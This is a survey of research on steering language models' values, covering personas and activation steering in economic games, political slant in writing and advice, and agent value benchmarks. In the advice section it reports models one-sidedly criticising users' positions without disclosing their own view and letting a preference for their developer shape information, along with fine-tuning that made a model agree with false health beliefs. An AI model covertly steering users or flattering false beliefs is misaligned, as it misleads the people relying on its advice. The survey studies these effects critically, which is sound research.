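The personas rank in a sensible order in both games, and the groups differ clearly in the dictator game. Contrary to prediction, though, altruistic personas didn't give significantly more than cooperative ones in that game. In most responses, the model gave either nothing or half, so the personas mainly changed how often it shared equally.

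The prisoner's dilemma results were less clear-cut. Cooperative personas behaved much like the controls. As predicted, they cooperated more with a partner who opened by cooperating, but they cooperated no less with a partner who always defected than with one who defected first and then copied their moves. Phelps and Russell expected altruistic personas to cooperate with everyone. The newest version of GPT-3.5 came close, cooperating at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner. The two older versions cooperated less with partners who defected.

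Selfish personas cooperated more than Phelps and Russell predicted, but this doesn't necessarily mean the personas failed. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the player's previous move, the player earns $22 by defecting in all six rounds, $30 by always cooperating, and $32 by defecting only in the last round. A selfish player who suspects that the partner will retaliate should therefore cooperate most of the time. One version of GPT-3.5 did cooperate more with tit-for-tat partners than with partners who always cooperated and so never retaliated. The other two versions showed no such difference.

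### Changing the activations instead of the prompt

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charity and helping coworkers, under instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. By contrasting the two conditions, they computed a steering direction for altruism, which they call a "persona vector". They then applied it while the model played six games, without putting a persona in the game's prompt.

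In the dictator game, the unsteered model gave $15 out of $100 on average. Steered toward altruism at a strength of 3, it gave as much as $55. The word "kind" appeared in its justifications 0.02 times per response without steering and 1.1 times at strength 3. When Sun and Zhang steered away from altruism, "utility" became common instead, but the effect on choices was weaker and less regular. Beyond a strength of −2, the model started offering more money again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Very strong steering in either direction made the responses less coherent, and some of the reasons no longer matched the choices.

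Sun and Zhang also found cases where the model's language changed more than its play. In their Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Between strengths 0 and 5, a model judge's altruism ratings tripled but the payment rose by only half. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because a payment that starts above $33 can't triple when the maximum is $100, and strength 5 is in the range where the model's responses were breaking down.

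The mismatch was clearer when they steered towards forgiveness. In the trust game, a player sends money to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. In this version, the partner had already betrayed the model once. The judge rated the steered responses as more forgiving, but the steered model sent less money, often around $30, and described this as a careful way to rebuild confidence. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and sent more. A smaller payment isn't more forgiving than a larger one, though it may be wise after a betrayal. If the judge's ratings were used as the stated score, *T* would be negative.

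Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce such changes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two dictator-game prompts that differed by one word, which made the player generous or selfish. The generous player gave away 49.1% of the money and the selfish one 22.1%. Without a persona the model gave 46.4%, so the generous prompt raised giving only slightly. Even the selfish player gave almost as much as people do on average.

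Zhang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts, about 0.02% of the total. Some of these features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, while others raised the likelihood of words such as "zero" and "minimal".

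To test whether the features affected the choice, they ran the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were also relatively active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing a similar number of features associated with quick, intuitive judgements cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features cut it by 0.6.

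Finally, they combined the features from the reasoning and intuitive groups into one steering vector and used it with no persona in the prompt. The vector came only from the dictator game, but it also shifted choices in the expected direction in the ultimatum, public-goods and trust games. In the trust game, the share of money sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the vector and fell to 2.8% with the vector reversed. Steering barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, which suggests that it doesn't simply make every number larger. But the puzzles have correct answers, which may be hard to shift. A stricter check would use a choice with no right answer and no recipient, such as how to divide an hour between two chores.

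### Prompts and activation steering compared

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with activation steering on Llama-3.3-70B. In its lottery task, the model chooses between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a larger or smaller prize. A player who cares only about the average payoff switches to the gamble once the larger prize passes 100 tokens. The unsteered model switched at about 125, which is mildly cautious.

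With a risk-taking persona, the model began to gamble when the prize was only 20 tokens. Even a winning gamble would pay less than the guaranteed 50, so this isn't what people normally mean by liking risk. The persona seems to have made the model choose whatever the prompt presented as risky, without weighing what it could win. Small changes in wording also had erratic effects. A "barely" risk-taking persona changed nothing, while a "slightly" risk-taking one gambled for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens.

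Activation steering gave finer control. When Fan and colleagues strengthened two features related to risk, the switching point moved to about 75 tokens, and to between 65 and 70 with stronger steering. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's choice from its activations, and steered along the direction the probe had learned. This let them place the switching point almost anywhere from 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about two. However, they had trained the probe on the model's own choices in the same kind of lottery. The small error shows precise control over that lottery, but it is little evidence of whether the model would also recommend riskier investments.

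More elaborate prompts didn't close the gap between prompting and activation steering in the lottery. Fan and colleagues added worked examples and varied how many of them took the gamble, but the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens. The same technique worked in the ultimatum game, where the lowest offer the model accepted ranged from roughly 10 to 40 tokens depending on the examples. The advantage of activation steering over prompting therefore depends on the task.

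The ultimatum results also depend on what counts as altruism. Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruistic because it lets the proposer keep the money, and their altruistic persona accepted offers as low as 10 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that steering towards generosity instead raised the minimum acceptable offer. They interpret this as a concern for fairness, and both readings are defensible.

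### What happens after the first move

Most of these experiments stop after one decision, and at that point a model can look more human than it is. Bin Tareaf's benchmark, SILICA, has models play public-goods and other games repeatedly in groups or pairs. When people play a public-goods game for ten rounds, they typically start by contributing about half of their points and end at around 15%. Many contribute only if others do, so they cut back when they see free-riding.

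In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed within ten percentage points of the human figure, so anyone who checked only that round would have concluded that most of the models behaved like people. By the last round, none of the eleven was that close. Contributions rose in seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, which went from 50% to 99%, and stayed the same in three. They fell only in Qwen3-32B, which went from 15% to zero and so didn't follow the human path either. A simple program that based its contributions on what others had done went from 48% to 7%.

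Those models had no value-laden persona, so the result concerns their default behaviour. It still matters for steering, because a persona may make a model's first contribution realistic but leave its responses to other players unrealistic.

Bin Tareaf also tested personas, and a self-interested one eliminated cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for two models that had otherwise always cooperated. But changes with no bearing on values also had large effects. Listing the two options in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points. A persona effect measured with a single prompt could partly reflect sensitivity to such changes, so the random variation in Phelps and Russell's prompts was a useful precaution.

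Reasoning also affects how much a persona can raise contributions. Li and Shirado used no personas and found that GPT-4o contributed in 96% of one-round public-goods games, while OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, contributed in 20%. All-o1 groups stayed near 20% over ten rounds. An altruistic persona could therefore raise o1's contributions much more than GPT-4o's. Most of the persona experiments used small or old models, so their effect sizes may not hold for current reasoning models.

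### Following an instruction or acting on a value

An obvious objection to many of these experiments is that a prompt containing "you are selfish" followed by "how much do you give?" nearly supplies the answer. A model that gives nothing may have followed an instruction about this one question, without acquiring anything that would affect an essay or a budget. Phelps and Russell even told the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier". The objection fits well with the persona that gambled for prizes of 20 tokens in Fan and colleagues' lottery.

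Training data also contains many accounts of how selfish and generous people play these games, so models may reproduce a familiar pattern regardless of the payoffs. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that rejecting an offer gave the responder 40 points. Only one of twelve models then used the acceptance threshold that the new payoffs called for. Another accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points.

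The reply is that a value prompt is an instruction, and a developer wants the model to follow it. The developer needs the prompt to keep working in situations it didn't describe, whether or not the model holds the value in some deeper sense. For example, GPT-3.5 gave more under prompts like "You are a compassionate social worker," which don't specify how many dollars to give.

Activation steering seems to strengthen this reply, since it changed choices with no persona in the prompt. But Zhang and colleagues, like Sun and Zhang, built their vectors by comparing a model's activations under opposite instructions, so the vectors may partly represent having been told to be generous. Evidence that the effect extends beyond the case that produced it would answer the objection for both prompts and vectors. The best such evidence here comes from Zhang and colleagues, who took a vector from the dictator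 game and used it in other games, although all of those games are about sharing money.

Personas that never mention payoffs can be used to look for wider effects. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short life stories, including those of a nurse with two children and an unemployed man with debts. Four small models played each character for 15 rounds of a game like the prisoner's dilemma, against a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini. Both players chose to split the money in about 74% of rounds. Characters the researchers classed as self-interested or analytical stole from a cooperative partner more often than the others did, so the stories had some effect. But two of the models split in every round of most of their sessions, and only two characters were in the analytical group. The partner also had no fixed strategy, so it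 is hard to separate the effect of a persona from the partner's reactions.

Unfamiliar games or payoffs are a stronger test, especially if they make the usual action wrong for the assigned value. If cooperating pays a player more whatever the partner does, a selfish player should cooperate, but a model that merely associates "selfish" with "defect" will still defect. Bin Tareaf built such a prisoner's dilemma, but SILICA changes only one thing at a time, so the self-interested persona played only the ordinary version. Another game in the benchmark rewards players for choosing the same name as their partner, so a selfish player should try to agree. Llama-3.1-8B never settled on a shared name by default but always did with the self-interested persona. This suggests that the persona did more than make the model uncooperative, though the result comes from only one model.

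How far a description carries over into play may also depend on how specific it is. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built profiles from records of human play, to simulate real people rather than to assign values. It tested the profiles on new participants under new rules. The score is 0 if the simulation matches people no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 if it matches them as well as a second human sample would.

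In public-goods games, simulations given a profile with a single feature, how sharply a person cut contributions after others behaved badly, scored 65.5. Simulations without a profile scored −1.0, and the best general-purpose personas scored 18.6. Profiles built from a different game did much worse. In that game, two players each request an amount of money, and one typical rule pays a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. The best single-feature profile from that game lowered the public-goods score to −68.0.

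A specific description therefore still helped when the rules changed but not, in this case, when the game changed, which is roughly what the correspondence principle would predict. The profiles also included a person's earlier moves as evidence, so the model may have learned from those examples as well as from the named trait. The score measures similarity to people, so a low score doesn't mean that the model ignored its profile.

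Repeated games test whether a persona responds to other players as its value requires. An altruistic player should keep giving to someone who exploits them, and a forgiving one should return to cooperation after a betrayal. A selfish player should cooperate with a partner who retaliates and exploit one who doesn't. A phrase such as "be selfish" doesn't spell out these sequences of moves. They are also easy to predict wrongly, as Phelps and Russell's expectation about selfish personas shows. Researchers therefore need to work out what each value implies against each kind of partner before they run the model.

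## Does political steering carry into essays, summaries and advice?

People mostly use language models to write text, though a model's choices are easy to count in games. Politics is a convenient subject for tests that use text because readers can often tell which side a piece favours. A model's political leaning can come from a prompt that assigns it or from training on slanted examples. It can also be the model's own, appearing when nobody has tried to steer the model politically.

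Models usually write slanted text when asked to, though they often hedge. It is much harder to predict from their essays how they will advise a user who is still deciding.

### Summaries

For *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights in the United States. Four models, all now old, summarised each article with a pro-Democratic slant, with a pro-Republican slant, and with no political instruction. The slanted summaries test an assigned leaning, and those written without a political instruction show the model's own leaning.

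The assigned slants changed the summaries' vocabulary. On immigration, words such as "comprehensive" and "reform" were more common in pro-Democratic summaries, while "security" and "fence" were more common in pro-Republican ones.

To find the models' own leaning, Vijay and colleagues trained one classifier to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones and another to tell them from pro-Republican ones. The default summaries were generally harder to tell from the pro-Democratic ones, with the largest difference in accuracy, 9.5 percentage points, on guns. On abortion, the classifiers told default summaries from pro-Democratic ones with only 52% to 67% accuracy. Guessing would get 50%, so in the lowest case, asking for a pro-Democratic summary had barely changed the text.

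This comparison doesn't prove that the default summaries were slanted, because it leaves out the articles. A faithful summary of a left-leaning article would also lean left. Models may also have exaggerated the Republican slant, which would make those summaries easy to recognise even if the default ones were neutral.

### Essays and other writing help

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured models' own leanings with requests taken from real chat logs. They removed the subject from each request, leaving templates such as "write a blog about", and inserted 212 political issues. Each issue had a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. They ran 1,000 templates on eight models and used a model judge to classify the stance of each response.

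On 180 issues, GPT-4o-mini gave the same kind of response to the neutral versions at least half the time. It was usually neutral on 69 of these issues and usually took a side on the other 111. Some of those sides are unsurprising, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust. But the model also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. On 20 issues for which Röttger and colleagues had votes from an American website, all the models were much closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

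The positive and negative versions test whether a model writes what the user asks for. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote positively about 167 issues and negatively about 197. Part of the gap probably comes from the 25 issues about crime and hateful ideology, which few people would want a model to praise. On nearly half of the issues where the model complied, its typical response also mentioned the other side.

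GPT-4o-mini's default stance on an issue limited how far a request could shift its writing. On issues where it more often wrote purely positive texts by default, it less often wrote purely negative ones when asked to (correlation −0.65).

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to six newer models before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks in Swedish. Models wrote in favour of a proposal 83% to 93% of the time when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it 97% to 99% of the time when the prompt called it a bad one. Without either cue, OpenAI's model usually wrote neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok usually wrote purely supportive text on 50. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences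 between parties was statistically significant.

Some of the supposedly neutral prompts were leading. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Such prompts may help explain why no model wrote mostly against any of the proposals. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Those proposals point in opposite political directions, so the models were probably following the prompts more than any leaning of their own. Grok scored −0.46 on the third gender and 1.92 on the repeal, a conservative pattern that leading prompts can't easily explain.

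In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared template prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to resemble real ones, on subjects such as immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine. When the prompts were meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's responses were on average 0.48 points from neutral on a scale from −2 to 2 with the templates, and 0.07 points with Claude's prompts. The phrase "and the appropriate policy response" in a template about climate change, for instance, implied that a response was needed. Real prompts were too scarce to show which set gave more accurate results, but human raters found Claude's prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templates less realistic. Studies that rely on templates may therefore overstate models' own leanings.

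Chalkidis also argues that writing tasks mostly measure compliance, because the user has asked for a slanted text. Even so, GPT 5.4 mini complied unevenly. Its texts scored about 1.8 out of 2 in favour of more immigration when users wanted that slant, but only 0.5 to 0.9 in favour of restriction when users wanted the opposite.

These writing studies asked for a slant in a particular text and didn't give the model a political identity. Research on personas suggests that an assigned identity works differently when its parts don't usually go together. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) compares personas whose political stance fits their background with personas whose stance doesn't. Steerability differed significantly between the two groups in 101 of 140 combinations of model and stance. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*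 (2026) describes a model that was trained specifically to follow personas but still often gave people with mixed views, such as a social liberal who supports military spending, one consistent outlook. A developer who assigns an unusual combination of values may therefore get essays that express a more familiar one.

### Leanings added by training

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about a single topic, such as race or immigration. The models' free-form answers on other topics usually shifted in the same direction. For example, GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. For Llama-2-7B, 100 examples about gender were enough to produce large shifts in its answers about the economy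 and race.

These answers are weaker evidence about ordinary writing than they seem. The template Chen and colleagues list for generating responses includes instructions for the model to reflect "a distinct political ideology" and state its position clearly. The answers are therefore closer to stated opinions than to essays a user might request for another purpose.

Later research found that the training data needn't look political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on factually defensible but slanted answers about economics. Its positions shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Putting a few slanted examples in the prompt predicted the direction of the shift, but fine-tuning moved the model further. In another experiment, training on food-safety answers made a model more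 likely to agree with users who held false beliefs about health, which is closer to a change in advice than a shift in stated positions is.

A model's political shift after fine-tuning doesn't always match the leaning of the data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both models' political beliefs changed substantially, but usually in similar ways. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can be misleading, because fine-tuning itself may cause some of the change. Chen et al. and Graham et al. each trained models in both political directions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the slant from that of fine-tuning.

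### Labelling hate speech

An assigned leaning could also affect how a model classifies other people's text. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave political personas to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The models took the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose economic scale runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and then judged whether each of 13,320 texts was hate speech.

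The personas strongly affected questionnaire answers, at least in the bigger models. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 with no persona, −7.4 as a Marxist and 6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. Some personas had only part of the intended effect. With the smallest model excluded, 74% of economic answers under the authoritarian-left persona leaned left, but only 48% of social answers leaned authoritarian, compared with 50% expected by chance.

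The effect on hate-speech labels was modest. The assigned ideology, the persona's wording and the context in the prompt each accounted for a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.14 in the probability that the model gave to "hate speech". But that analysis pooled texts about ten target groups. If a persona made a model stricter about insults to Christians and more lenient about insults to Muslims, the two changes would partly cancel. The result is therefore evidence that personas don't make models much stricter or more lenient overall, but weaker evidence that they leave individual decisions unchanged.

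### Advice to someone who is still deciding

People also ask models for help with decisions, where the model has more influence on the conclusion. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. The models were not assigned a leaning, so the main experiment concerns their own positions.

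Each question had two opposing answers and came in four framings, always in a new conversation:

- forced choice: the model has to pick an answer, which Pradhan and colleagues treat as its own side
- advocacy: the user asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one answer
- hypothetical: the user has been asked the question, leans towards one answer and wants help thinking it through
- advice: the user leans towards one answer and has to make the decision personally

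Two model judges scored each response from −4 to 4, without knowing which model had written it. Pradhan and colleagues set the signs so that a positive score supports the model's own side. Let *a* be the score when the user requests or leans towards the model's side, and *b* the score when the user requests or leans towards the other side. Then

own influence = (*a* + *b*) / 2

ask influence = (*a* − *b*) / 2

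A model that agrees fully with both users scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that moves both users to its own side scores 4 and 4, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. A model that argues against everyone scores −4 and 4. Its own influence is also 0, so challenging users doesn't by itself raise this measure.

In one hypothetical, a user wanted help deciding whether a small team should keep its code in a single repository or several. Claude Sonnet 5 had picked a single repository in the forced choice. Its response scored 2.0 when the user leaned towards a single repository and 2.5 when the user leaned towards several, giving an own influence of 2.25 and an ask influence of −0.25. In both responses, Claude offered to "pressure-test" the user's view and did not openly declare a side.

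In the advocacy framing, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. In the hypothetical framing, the same models behaved very differently from one another, even on public policy, where their own positions had the least effect:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Responses with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
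| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user's political leaning. Grok often didn't, and it opposed cancelling student debt whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse rarely reached a verdict, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

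When the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by about half a point on average and own influence hardly changed. Own influence was more than four times as large on moral questions as on policy questions, so a test limited to politics would leave out the subject where it was largest.

Users would often have had trouble noticing the push. In the hypothetical framing, models one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when it conflicted with their own side, and 16% of the time when it matched. In 85% of all these critical responses, the model didn't mention having a view. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of disclosure on practical questions whose answers are hard to check. Models' preferences, including a preference for their developer, affected the information they gave.

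Giving everyone the same advice isn't necessarily a slant, though. One of the questions is whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing, and telling everyone to stay seated is sensible. The forced choice may also reflect which arguments the model's training favours rather than a value it applies elsewhere. This objection is weaker for student debt, where informed people disagree. Pradhan and colleagues also used only one English prompt template per framing and didn't check the judges' scores against human ratings.

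### Why an even-handed essay test can miss a slant in advice

A request for an essay in favour of cancelling student debt already specifies the conclusion, so the model's own position has little effect on the answer. Pradhan and colleagues point out that the standard industry test of political even-handedness requests essays for both sides and compares them. Grok and Ministral both look even-handed on such a test, which can't detect that Grok would steer many undecided users towards its own side while Ministral would mostly agree with them.

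An essay test can still detect a model that refuses or hedges more for one side. In the experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, all six models argued both sides well, but GPT 5.4 mini wrote weaker texts for restricting immigration than for expanding it. The advocacy prompt may explain some of the difference, because it explicitly asks for the strongest argument, written as if by someone who holds the view. Everyday requests are often less explicit, so the model's own leaning can have more influence on the answer.

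Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internals of the three models with public weights. Ministral closely followed users' views on policy, but a probe trained on its activations identified the model's own position with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. The activations therefore contained information about the model's position even when its responses showed little sign of it.

They then used activation steering to push each model against its own side in the hypothetical framing. Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favour of its own side to −1.76. Ministral's responses also reversed, while Muse's barely moved. Random directions of the same strength had little effect. About half of Ministral's responses were garbled at full strength, but at half strength 96% were usable and they shifted the same way.

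The same steering hardly affected advocacy. All three models kept arguing the requested side at nearly full strength, although the trace of Qwen's own side grew from 0.03 to 0.50. This is direct evidence that how well steering transfers depends on the kind of text, since one intervention reversed two models' help with decisions but left their essays almost unchanged. A developer who tested only essays would have concluded that the intervention did nothing. However, it pushed against whatever side a model already held on each question, so it doesn't show how far a newly assigned political value would carry into other kinds of text.

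### Telling a steered value from deference

A model may also express a political view because the user seems to hold it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models a short biography of the user, then asked them questions based on national election surveys. Describing the user as liberal or conservative moved the answers of all eight models in this analysis towards the user's ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

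The user's wording also affected the model's answers, both multiple-choice and free-text. Replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" changed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models with public weights and 4.2% for closed ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested the biographies only with multiple choice, so the biography results don't show how a user's ideology would affect an essay.

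Deference to the user can easily be mistaken for successful steering. Suppose a developer instructs a model to favour lower taxes, and it then recommends a tax cut to a user who already wants one. The model may have applied the assigned value or agreed with the user. It is better to test the model with a user who wants higher public spending, because deference and the assigned value would then lead to different advice.

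The two measures from *Advising or Convincing?* can separate these effects if positive scores stand for the assigned side instead of the model's own. Suppose an unsteered model scores 3 with a user who wants lower taxes and −3 with a user who doesn't, and after steering it scores 4 and −1. The influence of the assigned side rises from 0 to 1.5, while ask influence falls only from 3 to 2.5, so the model has adopted some of the value but still defers a good deal to the user. A developer who tested only the first user would see a rise of one point and miss most of the effect, because 4 is the top of the scale.

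Testing users on both sides also matters because models don't defer equally to everyone. Outside writing tasks, Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini moved towards users who favoured more immigration but stayed close to neutral with users who wanted less. An experimenter who steered it to favour immigration and tested only users who agreed could mistake the model's own leaning, its deference, or both for the effect of steering. None of these studies assigned a model a political value and then compared the advice it gave both kinds of user with advice from an unsteered baseline, so they can't show how much an assigned leaning would affect advice to a user who disagrees with it.

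## Do assigned values show when a model acts as an agent?

A user can read all of the advice they ask for, but when they give a job to an agent, they mostly see the result and not the many choices the agent made along the way. Suppose an official asks an agent to schedule a year of school repairs. The agent can read the poor school's inspection report or rely on a summary. It can ask the official which school is more urgent or decide by itself. It can book the well-off school first because its paperwork is complete, and leave the poor school's application unfinished. Together, these choices determine which school gets a new roof, even though none of them is explicitly about equality.

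An assigned value can show in what an agent looks up, asks about, changes or leaves undone. Its influence can also fade, because every tool result adds text unrelated to the value and early steps limit what the agent can do later.

### How Agent-ValueBench works

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 394 simulated environments across 16 domains. Each environment is a small program that stores records and gives the agent functions to search, add, change or delete them.

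The benchmark has 4,335 tasks. For each one, the researchers paired an environment with two values from the same psychological inventory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote a job in which the values conflict. The task description doesn't mention the conflict, so the agent encounters it only while working. Gemini also wrote two reference trajectories (start-to-finish records of an agent's actions) for each task, one for each value. Each lists the observable steps, five or six on average, that an agent favouring that value would take. Psychologists reviewed all 5,120 draft tasks, repaired 558, rewrote 135 and threw out 785.

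The word "value" is used loosely here. Besides the Schwartz values, the 28 inventories include personality traits such as extraversion and beliefs such as the idea that one person can gain only at another's expense.

Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, turned the reference steps into a rubric for each task and used it to score the agents. Each question has a weight from 1 to 5 and is scored 0, 1 or 2, with a description of the behaviour that earns each score. As the judge, DeepSeek was instructed to rely first on changes to the records and tool outputs, then on the agent's tool calls, and last on the agent's written reasoning. An agent that claims to care about privacy but copies everyone's files should therefore score badly on privacy.

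The score for a value is its weighted total divided by the maximum possible total, on a scale from 0 to 10. If three questions have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the agent scores 2, 1 and 0 on them, it earns 13 of 20 possible points, or 6.5. The value in the pair with the higher score wins the task. A statistical model similar to Elo then ranks the values by their wins.

Checks against people supported the scoring. Psychologists who didn't know which value a reference trajectory was meant to express identified it by majority vote in 95% of 240 cases. In 100 trajectories by real agents, the judge and a panel of psychologists agreed in 92 on which value prevailed or whether the two were roughly equal. These results are good evidence that the judge applies the rubrics as people would, but weaker evidence about motives, since an agent that checks a record twice may do so out of caution or because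 its training rewarded double-checking.

### The same model answering and acting

Dong and colleagues ran 14 models in ReAct, a simple harness in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. One of the inventories covers five moral foundations:

- care: protecting others from suffering
- fairness: justice and rights
- loyalty: commitment to one's group
- authority: respect for hierarchy and tradition
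- purity: avoiding contamination and degradation

Loyalty had the highest average score (8.0) and purity the lowest (5.0). The models' overall averages on this inventory ranged only from 5.9 to 6.3, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that agents share a common profile of values. The tasks could also produce such a profile, because nearly every competent agent will look loyal if the loyal action is usually just the normal way to do the user's job. The overall averages also hide large differences on single values, such as authority, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.1 and Grok 4.20 scored 7.8.

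For four models, including GPT-5.4, they also turned the same items into multiple-choice questions. The same model's value priorities differed markedly between the two formats. Both formats measure choices, so this is a gap between written scenarios and acts rather than between a questionnaire and acts.

Noise is unlikely to explain a large difference between multiple-choice and agent results, because repeated agent runs gave similar rankings (a rank agreement of 0.86, where 1 means identical). But the formats differ in more than whether the model acts. A multiple-choice question presents both options, whereas an agent may act without ever identifying an alternative. Scoring also differs, because a multiple-choice answer picks one option and an agent run can earn points for both values.

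Dong and colleagues back up this comparison with a theorem, which they present as a theoretical reason to think that an agent's values differ from those of its underlying model. It starts from the evidence about values that a test produces. Let *ν* be the probability distribution of that evidence, so that *ν* might give a probability of 0.3 to "deleted the record without asking". They define a value profile as the average score that this evidence would get under every possible scoring rule *f* (with bounded scores):

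*V* = (∫ *f* d*ν*, for every *f*)

By the theorem, the text-only profile and the agent profile are equal exactly when the two tests have the same distribution *ν*. If the distributions are the same, every scoring rule has the same average in both tests, so the profiles are equal. For the converse, one scoring rule gives 1 point if the record was deleted without asking and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of that event. Every event has a rule like this, so equal profiles give every event the same probability in both tests, which means the distributions are the same.

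Another part of the theorem is that the profiles match for every possible model only if the two tests convert every model output into evidence in the same way. The proof is to apply the previous result, for each output, to a model that always produces that output.

The theorem adds very little to the definitions. A profile that contains the probability of every event is a complete description of the evidence, so the theorem amounts to the claim that two complete descriptions match when the things they describe match. It would apply just as well to two wordings of the same questionnaire. It also doesn't indicate how large a difference to expect, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a claim that agent and model values must differ.

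The set-up also assumes that both tests receive the same model outputs and differ only in how they turn these into evidence. But a real agent produces different outputs, because it reads tool results that a chatbot never sees. The argument that agents' values differ from those of their models therefore depends on the experiments.

### How much the harness matters

Dong and colleagues then ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in other harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Each model was tested in at least three harnesses, including ReAct. Nobody steered the models, but their scores still varied across harnesses. In 74% of the 93 combinations of model and value, the highest and lowest scores were more than one point apart, and in 26% they were more than two points apart. Sonnet ranked authority last of the five moral foundations in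 ReAct and second in Claude Code.

Switching the harness from ReAct to Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 6.0 to 3.3 but raised Kimi's from 4.2 to 7.7. A developer therefore can't assume that a harness's effect on one model applies to another.

Chance accounts for some of these shifts, but probably not most. The standard deviation of scores across repeated runs averaged 0.31, so the highest and lowest scores from three or four runs of an unchanged agent would typically differ by about half a point.

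The claim that harnesses matter about as much as model families is harder to accept. Dong and colleagues compare the harness ranges with differences of 0.33 to 1.25 points between models. But the model differences are between averages over all the values in an inventory, where high and low scores cancel out, while the harness ranges are for single values. On authority alone, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok were 5.7 points apart in the same harness.

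A test of steering has to run the baseline in the same harness as the steered agent. Otherwise a change of harness could look like the effect of an assigned value.

### Steering with prompts and with skills

To test steering, Dong and colleagues gave each of the three models a target ranking of the five moral foundations, chosen to be far from the model's own. In ReAct, they put the target ranking in the prompt. In the other harnesses, they supplied it as a skill, a file of instructions that the harness makes available to the agent.

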